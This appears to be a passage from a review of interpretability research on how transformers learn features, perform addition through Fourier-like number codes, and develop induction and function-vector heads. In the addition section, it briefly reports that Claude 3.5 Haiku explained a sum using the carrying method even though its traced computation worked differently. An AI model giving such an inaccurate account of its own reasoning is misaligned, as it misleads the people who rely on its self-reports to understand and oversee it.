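Rofin and colleagues ask how training could produce a representation that is readable almost everywhere but weaker where the next move does not depend on it. They call a feature useless at a given position if some model could predict the next token perfectly without computing it. In Othello, a disc is useless on a given turn if flipping it would leave the set of legal moves unchanged, though it may become useful a few turns later.

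Their explanation divides up the gradient. Consider the residual stream after layer 3 at the twentieth move. The training signal that shapes what the model computes there has three parts:

total gradient = direct + pre-cached + shared

The direct part comes from the loss on move 21 and passes through this point in the stream. The pre-cached part comes from the loss on later moves, because attention heads at those positions can read the stream at move 20. The shared part comes from every path that bypasses this point. It still matters because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a change that improves the computation at move 40 also changes the computation at move 20.

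These parts make up the whole gradient, because every path from the loss back to the parameters either passes through the chosen point or does not, and a path that does starts from the loss on either the next token or a later one. To separate the parts, the researchers compute the gradient a second time while blocking it at that point. This gives the shared part, and subtracting it from the full gradient leaves the other two.

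*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced the term "pre-caching" and a way to prevent it, called "myopic" training. In myopic training, later positions can still read earlier ones, but the gradient from a later token's loss stops before it reaches the earlier activations. Rofin and colleagues added a method that prevents sharing by using one set of parameters before a chosen position and another after it.

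### The most frequent token so far

A toy task called Majority shows how a model can learn a feature at positions where the feature is useless. Each sequence starts with ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of three. The next ten all repeat the most frequent token in the first ten, or come from the tied tokens if there is a tie.

Suppose the sequence starts "B A B C". The most frequent token so far is B, but this does not help predict the fifth token, which is random. The count becomes useful only at the tenth position, where the model has to predict the first token of the second half. A single attention head can find the most frequent token by giving equal weight to every token so far, because that token then makes up the largest share of the average. Because the head uses the same parameters at the fourth position, it computes B there too.

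The researchers trained two-layer transformers with pre-caching blocked, sharing blocked, both blocked, or neither blocked. All four learned the task. Probes for the most frequent token did worst over the first half when both were blocked, and restoring either one improved them. In the normal model, the shared part contributed most to the feature before the tenth token, and the direct part contributed most from the tenth token on, where the feature becomes useful.

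Pre-caching is essential when a computation needs two steps of attention. In a second task, Conditioned Majority, the later tokens depend on which token most often followed "A" in the first half. The first layer can mark each token that follows an "A", and the second layer can count the marked tokens. Marking a token doesn't help predict the next one, which is random, so training encourages marking only through the loss on later positions. Models with pre-caching reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on the first token of the second half, compared with 76 per cent without it. The account is still incomplete, because although pre-caching clearly drove the marking when the two halves had separate parameters, the normal model showed no clear pattern. The researchers think it may have learned a shortcut.

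### Tracing the board through training

To apply this analysis to a trained model, the team needed to measure how much each part of the gradient contributed to a feature. They first trained the model to the end and fitted a probe for the feature. They then repeated the training run exactly, with the same starting parameters and the same data in the same order. At each step they compared the probe's reading with its reading in the finished model:

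mismatch = ½ × (current reading − final reading)²

For example, suppose the current reading is 0.2 and the final one is 0.8, so the mismatch is 0.18. A training step raises the reading by 0.10, of which the direct part contributes 0.06, the pre-cached part 0.03 and the shared part 0.01. Each part's influence is its contribution multiplied by 0.6, the gap between the two readings before the step, so the influences are 0.036, 0.018 and 0.006. Their sum, 0.060, is close to the actual fall in the mismatch, 0.055, and the approximation improves as the steps get smaller. Adding up each part's influences over the whole run gives an estimate of how far it moved the feature towards its final form. A negative total means the part moved the feature away from that form.

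Probes of a six-layer transformer trained on about five million random Othello games decoded useful discs better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap widened with depth. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the total influences, which were computed separately for turns when a disc was useful and turns when it was useless.

| Part of the gradient | Discs that affect the next move | Discs that do not |
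|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part strengthens the representation of discs that are useful for the next move but has no clear effect on discs that are not. These discs still receive a positive signal from the other two parts. Most of it comes from sharing, because the parameters that track a disc when it matters also run when it doesn't. The rest arises because a disc that is irrelevant now may determine which moves are legal later.

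This reconciles the earlier findings. Li and Nanda could read nearly the whole board from the model because even discs that are useless for predicting the next move receive some training signal. The model is worse at separating boards with the same legal moves because the discs that differ between them lack the direct signal. Of the four questions, this evidence addresses the one about origin, since the researchers measured the gradient throughout training instead of inferring its role from the finished model.

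The link to the fragility results is less direct. Rofin and colleagues measured how well probes could read individual discs, while Vafa and colleagues measured how different networks generalised from new labels. Neither group removed the direct signal and then repeated the test for inductive bias. The influence figures also come from a single training run, cover only the 16 central squares on every fourth turn, and vary a good deal between turns. Pre-caching may matter more than its small figures suggest, because blocking it made the Othello model train less stably, predict moves worse and represent the board much more weakly.

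### Pre-caching in ordinary text

Rofin and colleagues next trained four-layer transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. The average loss was 2.53 nats with normal training and 3.29 with pre-caching blocked, so blocking it cut the typical probability given to the correct token by more than half. But probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model, and the direct part influenced these features more than the pre-cached part did. Simple syntax therefore does not seem to need pre-caching.

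The team found one feature that, in the middle two layers, pre-caching influenced more than the direct part did. Each training example was a 64-token excerpt from a longer story, and the feature was how far into the full story a token came. The experiment does not show which other features account for the large difference in loss.

Blocking pre-caching did much less harm in an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on short passages from web documents, and the loss rose only from 3.28 to 3.40. A version that could not read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model was still using a great deal of information from earlier text. Wu and colleagues call such information "breadcrumbs", meaning features that help with the immediate next token and also help later. In their experiments on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion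 parameters, blocking pre-caching did more harm in larger models. The TinyStories models were harmed more than GPT-2 despite being much smaller, so size alone cannot explain the difference. The TinyStories and GPT-2 experiments also differed in their text and amount of training.

### Features in a finished language model

Measuring influence requires a second training run, which is too expensive for a large language model. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues therefore used an approximation that needs only the finished model. They took features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 15, removed each one at the token where it was most active, and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

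Q = total change in predictions after the next token / change in the next-token prediction

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.02 and the later predictions by a total of 0.10, Q is 5. The researchers showed that Q estimates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence if we assume, among other approximations, that the model fits its data perfectly. The estimate holds only for parameters close to the finished model's, so it cannot show which part of the gradient first produced a feature. A feature with a high Q could have first formed because it helped predict the next token.

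Among the 14,565 features with a large enough effect to analyse, those with the highest and lowest Q were disproportionately related to code, mathematics or the structure of text. The highest Q, about 13,700, belonged to a feature for programming terms associated with class and method definitions. The lowest, 0.002, belonged to one for web code that refers to scripts and stylesheets. These labels are approximate, because one language model wrote the descriptions of the features and another sorted them into categories. In a second test, which did not use the descriptions, the researchers strengthened features with a high Q, and the model wrote more code and punctuation than average. They found no such effect for features with a low Q.

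### Looking ahead without planning

Researchers can often predict later tokens from a model's activations at the current one, which is called look-ahead. Wu and colleagues proposed pre-caching as one possible cause. To test this, Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from Gemma's residual stream. The directions these maps relied on matched features with a low Q better than features with a high Q. Look-ahead in this model therefore seems to come mainly from breadcrumbs, such as a feature for a sentence's topic that could help predict both the next word and several after it. However, this is a correlation across thousands of features, so a few could still serve to prepare for later text.

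How far ahead a model prepares also depends on what it has to learn. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared small transformers trained on different artificial tasks. The activations mostly carried information about the next few tokens when the sequences were generated by a grammar, but they carried information about much later tokens when the task required finding a path through a graph.

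Rhyming couplets offer a test in larger models, since the first line determines the sound that should end the second. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of more than ten sizes. Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, and were more accurate in larger models. But replacing the activations there changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models still relied on the last word of the first line while writing the second. In Gemma-3-27B, control of the rhyme moved from that word to the line break at around layer 30, and five attention heads accounted for about 90 per cent of the transfer. Ma and Rui studied models that were already trained, so their results do not show whether pre-caching produced this ability.

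## Addition in a small solved network and in large language models

Researchers have worked out almost completely how some very small networks add. Large language models represent numbers in much the same way, but they do not necessarily add in the same way. Researchers who tested this have proposed several different mechanisms. In the best-studied case, a model answering questions about months, the model did not use the method suggested by the small networks.

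### Adding on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The network had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so the answer to 100 + 20 was 7. It had four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its only input was two number tokens and an equals sign, and nothing in the tokens showed that 8 comes after 7. The team trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

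A clock face does the same kind of sum modulo 12. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 lies at 210 degrees and 8 at 240. Together they make 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock. A network can store each angle as a cosine and a sine, then combine them with two standard identities:

cos(210° + 240°) = cos 210° cos 240° − sin 210° sin 240° = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

sin(210° + 240°) = sin 210° cos 240° + cos 210° sin 240° = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

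A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 correspond to 90 degrees. The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. Here 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers around one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to tell apart easily. The trained network used five circles at once, with consecutive numbers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart instead of one. If the five circles had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2.

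The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A sum of five such cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores, and most of the neurons (433 of 512) responded almost entirely to a single circle. The output depended on ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27 nats, worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, while removing everything else halved the original loss.

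### From memorised pairs to a general rule

The network answered the training pairs perfectly long before it could answer new ones. Its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues knew which five circles the finished network used, so they could go back through training and measure how well it did with only those circles and without them.

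For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five circles. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed, but removing the circles increasingly harmed its answers on the training pairs, so the general mechanism was already forming. The sudden improvement came in a clean-up phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, when the memorised answers faded.

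Both later phases seem to depend on weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The rule favours the circles because they solve the task with smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network never generalised. With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared. Barez and colleagues describe a later theory in which the two mechanisms compete. It correctly predicted two new effects. A network that has generalised can go back to memorising if training continues on too few examples, and a network trained on an intermediate amount of data may generalise only in part.

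These measurements answer the question of use and partly answer the question of origin. They are less useful for prediction, because both measures require the five frequencies from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), a later paper on the same task, says that explaining the training process as clearly as the finished algorithm is still an open problem.

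### Two algorithms for one circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that networks can place numbers on circles yet add them with different algorithms. Their standard one-layer transformer added angles, a method they call the Clock. A version with constant attention, which could not vary the weight it gave to each input, also placed the numbers on circles but computed the sum differently.

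This second network averages the positions of the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 225 degrees. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on the line through these two points and the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer by identifying the line closest to the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the regions around the lines look like slices.

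The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7, for example, is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. The signal also weakens as the midpoint gets closer to the centre. The constant-attention network's scores showed this pattern. When the team restricted the network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Using several circles compensates for the weakness because a pair that is opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. Accuracy was 33 per cent with one circle and 91 per cent with three.

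Small changes in a network's width or in how freely its attention could vary were enough to switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks used neither and arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Because the Clock and the Pizza both arrange numbers in circles, finding the circles was not enough to tell which of the two a network used.

Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*, partly explain why the circles appear. They studied networks with one hidden layer, no attention and neurons that square their input. They assumed that training finds the solution with the largest margin for a given size of weights, where the margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. They proved that in such a solution each neuron responds to waves of a single frequency, and that every possible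 frequency appears somewhere in the network. For addition modulo 113 that would be 56 frequencies, but the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used five, so the theorem does not apply unchanged even to another small network.

### Rough size and last digit

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that language models put numbers on circles, even though ordinary addition has no wraparound and so gives no obvious reason to do this. The codes for number tokens contain strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave with period 10 has the same value at 8, 18 and 108, so it carries the last digit, and a wave with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

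The team's main experiments used GPT-2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on addition problems with numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7 per cent of new problems right. To see what each layer contributed, they converted its output into scores for the possible answers. For 15 + 93, some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8, so that together they favoured 108 over the other answers.

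Zhou and colleagues then filtered waves out of the outputs of the attention heads, the feed-forward layers or both. The table gives the model's accuracy after each change. Short periods here are about 10 or less.

| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors fit these separate roles. Removing long waves from the feed-forward layers typically left answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but with the right last digit, while removing short waves from attention left them wrong by less than 6.

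When the team trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, it did not develop these waves and reached only 94.4 per cent accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small reached only 54 per cent from scratch, but 100 per cent in all five runs when the team gave it the number codes from a pre-trained model and kept them fixed. Pre-training on text had therefore produced number codes that make exact addition much easier to learn.

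The main model had extra training on addition, so it could have developed a method that ordinary language models lack. But the team found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, two open models that were given only a few worked examples in the prompt instead of extra training. When GPT-J got a sum wrong, it was off by a multiple of ten 93 per cent of the time, as expected if it worked out the last digit separately from the size of the sum.

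In 2025, Anthropic reported a similar division in its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, after tracing how features influenced one another as the model answered. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the sum at about 92. A parallel path used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which did not match the computation the researchers had traced.

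### A bag of heuristics or a rotation

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that waves are only part of the mechanism. They studied what made individual neurons respond in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, with no extra training on arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, one neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons responded, for example, when the first number was even or when dividing the result by a certain number left a particular remainder. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the top answer.

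The team calls this a bag of heuristics, a collection of simple rules with no overall procedure. For each of the four basic operations in Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. The team sorted 91 per cent of these neurons into types of rule. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further because several kinds of rule contribute to each answer.

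The rules also plausibly explain the model's mistakes. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons together added less to the right answer's score.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, and reached almost the opposite conclusion. They describe the representation of a number as a generalised helix, which combines a line for the number's size with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each circle takes two values and the line takes one, so nine values describe a number.

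To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a problem such as a + b, then restored the original number's activations, either in full or in a simplified form. In GPT-J, restoring the full activations raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34. Restoring only the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions that captured the most variance and 3.09 for a polynomial of the same size. The helix did worse than those nine directions on some other tasks, such as dividing by 5 or multiplying by 1.5, so it is probably not the only way these models represent numbers.

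In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the last token. The feed-forward layers from 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as evidence for the Clock algorithm, but they could not find the step where the model multiplies cosines and sines, which would distinguish the Clock from other ways of combining two circles into a third. The helix for the sum had less influence on the output in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

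This disagreement is partly about how to describe what the neurons do. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads the period-10 circle. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is harder to describe with short-period waves, but longer-period waves can pick out a range. Both analyses also depend on the researchers' choices. Nikankin and colleagues defined their types of rule by looking at the neurons, and Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because people count in tens.

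The accounts conflict over where the exact computation happens. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of it to attention heads, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the heads in GPT-J mainly move numbers around and the feed-forward layers add them. Both findings may be right, since the models were different and one had extra training on addition. All three groups worked with numbers that fit in a single token. Models that split numbers into digits, such as Gemma-2-9B, must also combine the digits.

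### Months added as ordinary numbers

Months and weekdays seemed to be a case where a language model might use the small network's method. They repeat in a cycle, models represent them on circles, and Engels and colleagues had reported that models use those circles to add. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model correctly answered 82 per cent of the month questions with intervals of up to a year, 92 per cent of the weekday questions and 97 per cent of the hour questions.

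The team searched the residual stream for small subspaces that held the starting month, the interval or the answer. They accepted a subspace if copying its contents from one question into another changed the model's answer accordingly. At the last token of the question, the starting month and the interval were present just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, and the answer was present just after it. But the months did not form a reliable circle at that position until layers 22 to 25, although they did form one at the word "August" itself.

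At layer 18, the model computes an ordinary sum. August is the eighth month, so the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that 14 wraps around to. It did so about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying activations from the question about August into an addition problem tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114.

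The model distinguished between sums of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March. When the team copied activations from questions with these sums into an addition problem, the model produced different numbers. Rotation around a circle of twelve months would have lost this difference. The model also kept the sum in many questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October". Activations copied from questions like this produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

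Most of layer 18's contribution to addition comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86 per cent. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, whether the question is about months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add together like arrows to give the angle of the sum on that group's circle. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and disabling them shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

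These results suggest that heuristics and rotation can be two descriptions of one process, at least in this layer. One neuron responds both to starting numbers that are multiples of 5 and to intervals that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. On its own, it looks like one of Nikankin's rules, but together with the rest of its group it helps produce a position on a circle, as in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account. The waves are also the ones Zhou and colleagues found, although here the neurons do the adding.

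The circle of months was real, but researchers inferred the wrong algorithm from it. Circles were already known to be compatible with both the Clock and the Pizza algorithms. The mistake was larger in Llama, because the circles relevant to the computation had periods based on ten and did not represent the months at all. Researchers could discover this only by intervening on the computation itself. The finding also fits Gupta and colleagues' evidence against a continuous dial of weekdays in Llama.

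Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that involve counting forward. They did not work out how the later layers turn 14 into February. To steer the model through the waves alone, they had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that other features contribute to the answer.

Other models also seem to use similar circuits for arithmetic when the wording changes. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, extracted circuits from five models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar. The models used a different circuit when given the same expression but asked only to spell out the words, so the input alone does not determine which parts a model uses.

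### Why text gives numbers these periods

Predicting text rarely requires computing a remainder, so it is not obvious why pre-training should produce waves of period 2, 5 and 10. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution* that the waves themselves need little explanation. Peaks at the same periods appear in the codes of every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and in a count of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a text collection. People write round numbers more often, so the counts rise and fall with periods such as ten.

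A model can have a peak of this kind without being able to use the last digit. Suppose a model codes each number below 100 as three times its last digit plus ten times its tens digit. The code climbs from 0 for the number 0 to 27 for 9, then drops to 10 for the number 10, and the pattern repeats every ten numbers. But numbers ending in 3 get the codes 9, 19, 29 and so on, while numbers ending in 6 get 18, 28, 38 and so on. The two groups are interleaved, so no linear probe could separate them. Fu and colleagues proved that a code can have a peak of any size even when a probe does almost no better than chance.

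They therefore trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages and tested whether a linear probe could read the last digit. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had an even larger peak at period 10 but scored about 0. Its score rose only after the team gave it residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

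To find out where the usable codes came from, the team changed the training text and trained the transformer again.

| Change to the numbers in the text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45 |
| Each sequence's numbers swapped with those of another sequence | 29 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

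The peaks remained after all of these changes. The usable codes depended both on the words around a number and on other numbers nearby. The score also rose with longer context, from 41 with a two-token context to 72 with a 64-token context. This resembles Karkada and colleagues' explanation of the circle of months, but pair counts account for less of the result here. Word2vec, trained on the same text, scored only 29, well below the transformer that was never shown two numbers together.

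The periods come from the base in which people write numbers. Probes for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, which share no factor with ten, performed near chance. When Fu and colleagues trained models on base-15 addition instead of ordinary text, probes succeeded for 3, 5 and 15.

Training on addition alone produced usable codes only when the numbers were long enough to need several tokens. The models split long numbers into groups of three digits, so to add two nine-digit numbers a model has to work out each group modulo 1,000, a problem like the small network's. When every number fitted in one token, results varied from run to run. With the widely used AdamW training algorithm, one run showed grokking and another never generalised. During pre-training on text, in contrast, the peaks and probe scores both rose smoothly.

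This work answers one of the four questions, where the codes for number tokens come from, because the team changed the training data and observed the result. It does not show how pre-training builds the neurons that add. The nearest evidence comes from checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, where Nikankin and colleagues found that the rules accumulated gradually from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic. At each checkpoint they examined, most of the rules' contribution (79 per cent on average) came from neurons that the finished model also used as heuristics. They found no sign that these rules had replaced an earlier mechanism, so this model does not seem to have learned to add the way the small network did, by replacing memorised answers with a general rule.

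## From copying patterns to abstract rules in the prompt

Language models can use patterns that appear only in the prompt. If a story gives a family an invented surname, a model can predict that surname later. If a prompt lists a few words with their opposites, the model can supply the opposite of another word. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model uses the context without changing its parameters. Repeating the surname takes only literal copying, but the list of opposites requires the model to identify a relation and apply it to a new word. The circuit for literal copying is among the best understood in transformers, and some researchers suspect that more abstract abilities develop from it.

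### Two heads that continue a pattern

Suppose the text so far is "A B C A". B followed A the first time, so B is a good guess for the next token. A pair of attention heads in different layers can make this prediction. The first, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The residual stream at B then encodes both B and the fact that A came before it. In a later layer, the second head, called an induction head, computes a query at the final A that matches any position preceded by an A. The key at B matches, so the induction head attends to B, copies its identity and raises B's score as the next token.

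The circuit needs two layers because a head in the first layer computes its key at B from the code for B, which contains nothing about the A before it. Attending to the first A would not help either, because each position can read only earlier ones, so the stream there contains nothing about B. GPT-2 seems to have another two-layer version of the circuit, in which an early head copies the position of the first A to the final A, and a later head attends to the position just after the first A. In both versions, the same weights work for any A and B, so a model can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens even if that sequence never occurred in training.

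### An abrupt change early in training

Researchers at Anthropic described the circuit in 2021, in two-layer models without feed-forward neurons. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether it could account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They tracked 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in models with at least two layers, then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

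Induction heads formed in the same window, which is visible as a bump in the loss curve. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning. In models with more layers, predictions changed as copying would imply. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, these models became better at completing "The Dursleys" after it had appeared once, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

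A coincidence in timing doesn't show that the heads caused the improvement, so the team changed the architecture to let each head mix the key at one position with the key at the position before. This gives a single layer information that normally takes two layers to obtain. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The team also removed individual heads from small trained models. In models without feed-forward neurons, almost all the in-context learning depended on induction heads. In small models with feed-forward neurons, the removals showed that the heads contribute to in-context learning, but gave only suggestive evidence that they account for most of it.

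The evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Olsson and colleagues ran no removal experiments on them and had only about 15 checkpoints from each training run. Other mechanisms that combine two layers could have formed in the same window and caused part of the improvement. The team described its case as preliminary and indirect.

They also found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that could copy random sequences but matched patterns more loosely in other text. As the model processed a French or German translation of an English sentence, one head attended to the English word due to be translated next. Another worked on lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the first word was a month or a colour, the second was an animal or a fruit, and the combination determined the number. At the colon, this head directed about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines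 with the same combination. The team suggested that the copying circuit could also do this by comparing abstract features instead of exact tokens. These are a few selected examples, but they made it plausible that copying and abstraction share a mechanism.

### What has to come together

An induction head lowers the loss only if a repeated token tends to be followed by the same token as before. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates this condition into two measurable properties. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier one, and reliability is the share of those repeats that have the same successor as before. In "A B C A B D", two of the six tokens are repeats, and only the repeated A has the same successor, so the frequency is one-third and the reliability is one-half. The paper starts from the hypothesis that induction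 heads cannot form without repeated pairs of tokens like "A B".

The usual explanation for the suddenness is that neither head helps much alone. The induction head can't find a match until the previous-token head has marked B, and the mark doesn't help prediction at the final A until another head uses it. In the terms used for Othello, part of the training signal for the mark must come through pre-caching, because the induction head reduces loss later in the text. The mark could also begin as a breadcrumb, since knowing the previous word helps predict the next one.

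In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested the parts by interfering with training. They trained two-layer transformers on short sequences of images with labels. Each sequence showed two images, each followed by its label, and then a third image from one of the same two classes, which the model had to label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them didn't help. The model first settled at 50 per cent accuracy by choosing between the two labels in the sequence. Its accuracy then jumped to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

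The team repeated the training while holding chosen activations fixed, a method they call clamping. This let them identify three sub-circuits that each develop smoothly and whose interaction may produce the sudden jump. Earlier work had focused on how the head finds the right position, but Singh and colleagues found that the timing of the jump also depends on the sub-circuit that copies the label to the output, which many researchers had assumed was easy to learn.

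Their results also show that removing a head can make it look unimportant when it isn't. The strongest induction head achieved 98 per cent accuracy with every other head in its layer switched off, but the others did about as well without it, so removing only that head would have had almost no effect. Each head in the second layer could also learn the task if it was the only one active throughout training, but it took longer. The extra heads are therefore unnecessary in the finished model but speed up learning.

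*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studied a still simpler task in a modified transformer and proved that training never leaves a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible parameters. In experiments, just three of those dimensions accounted for how the induction head formed. The time the head took to form grew with the square of the context length. Few other cases offer such a forecast of timing, but this one applies only to the simplified model.

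### Heads that carry a task

Literal copying cannot complete "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", because the prompt contains no earlier "big" to match. In 2023 and 2024, two research groups found that the outputs of certain attention heads encode the task itself (here, giving the antonym). They called this encoding a function vector. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without any examples.

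In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used a test from that earlier work to find the heads responsible. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. Then they shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that "hot" might be paired with "short", and inserted the head's average output. If this raised the score of the correct answer, the head had supplied information about the task that the shuffled examples lacked. In most of the models, adding the combined output of the top 2 per cent of heads restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

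They compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2 per cent of heads of each kind did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. The two kinds were still related, because function-vector heads typically scored higher on the induction test than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads.

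This correlation had affected earlier removal experiments. Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept any that were also function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping induction heads reduced accuracy much more. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two removals had similar effects, so results from that model alone would not have predicted those in the larger ones.

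The finding contradicts the 2022 results less directly than it seems to, because the two teams measured different things. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did. Function-vector heads mattered more for learning a task from examples. Much of the drop in loss may come from repeated names and phrases, which an induction head can copy.

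In the Pythia checkpoints, induction heads consistently appeared before function-vector heads, at around step 1,000 of 143,000 compared with around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head moved in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads do several jobs at once, but doubt it because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts accuracy.

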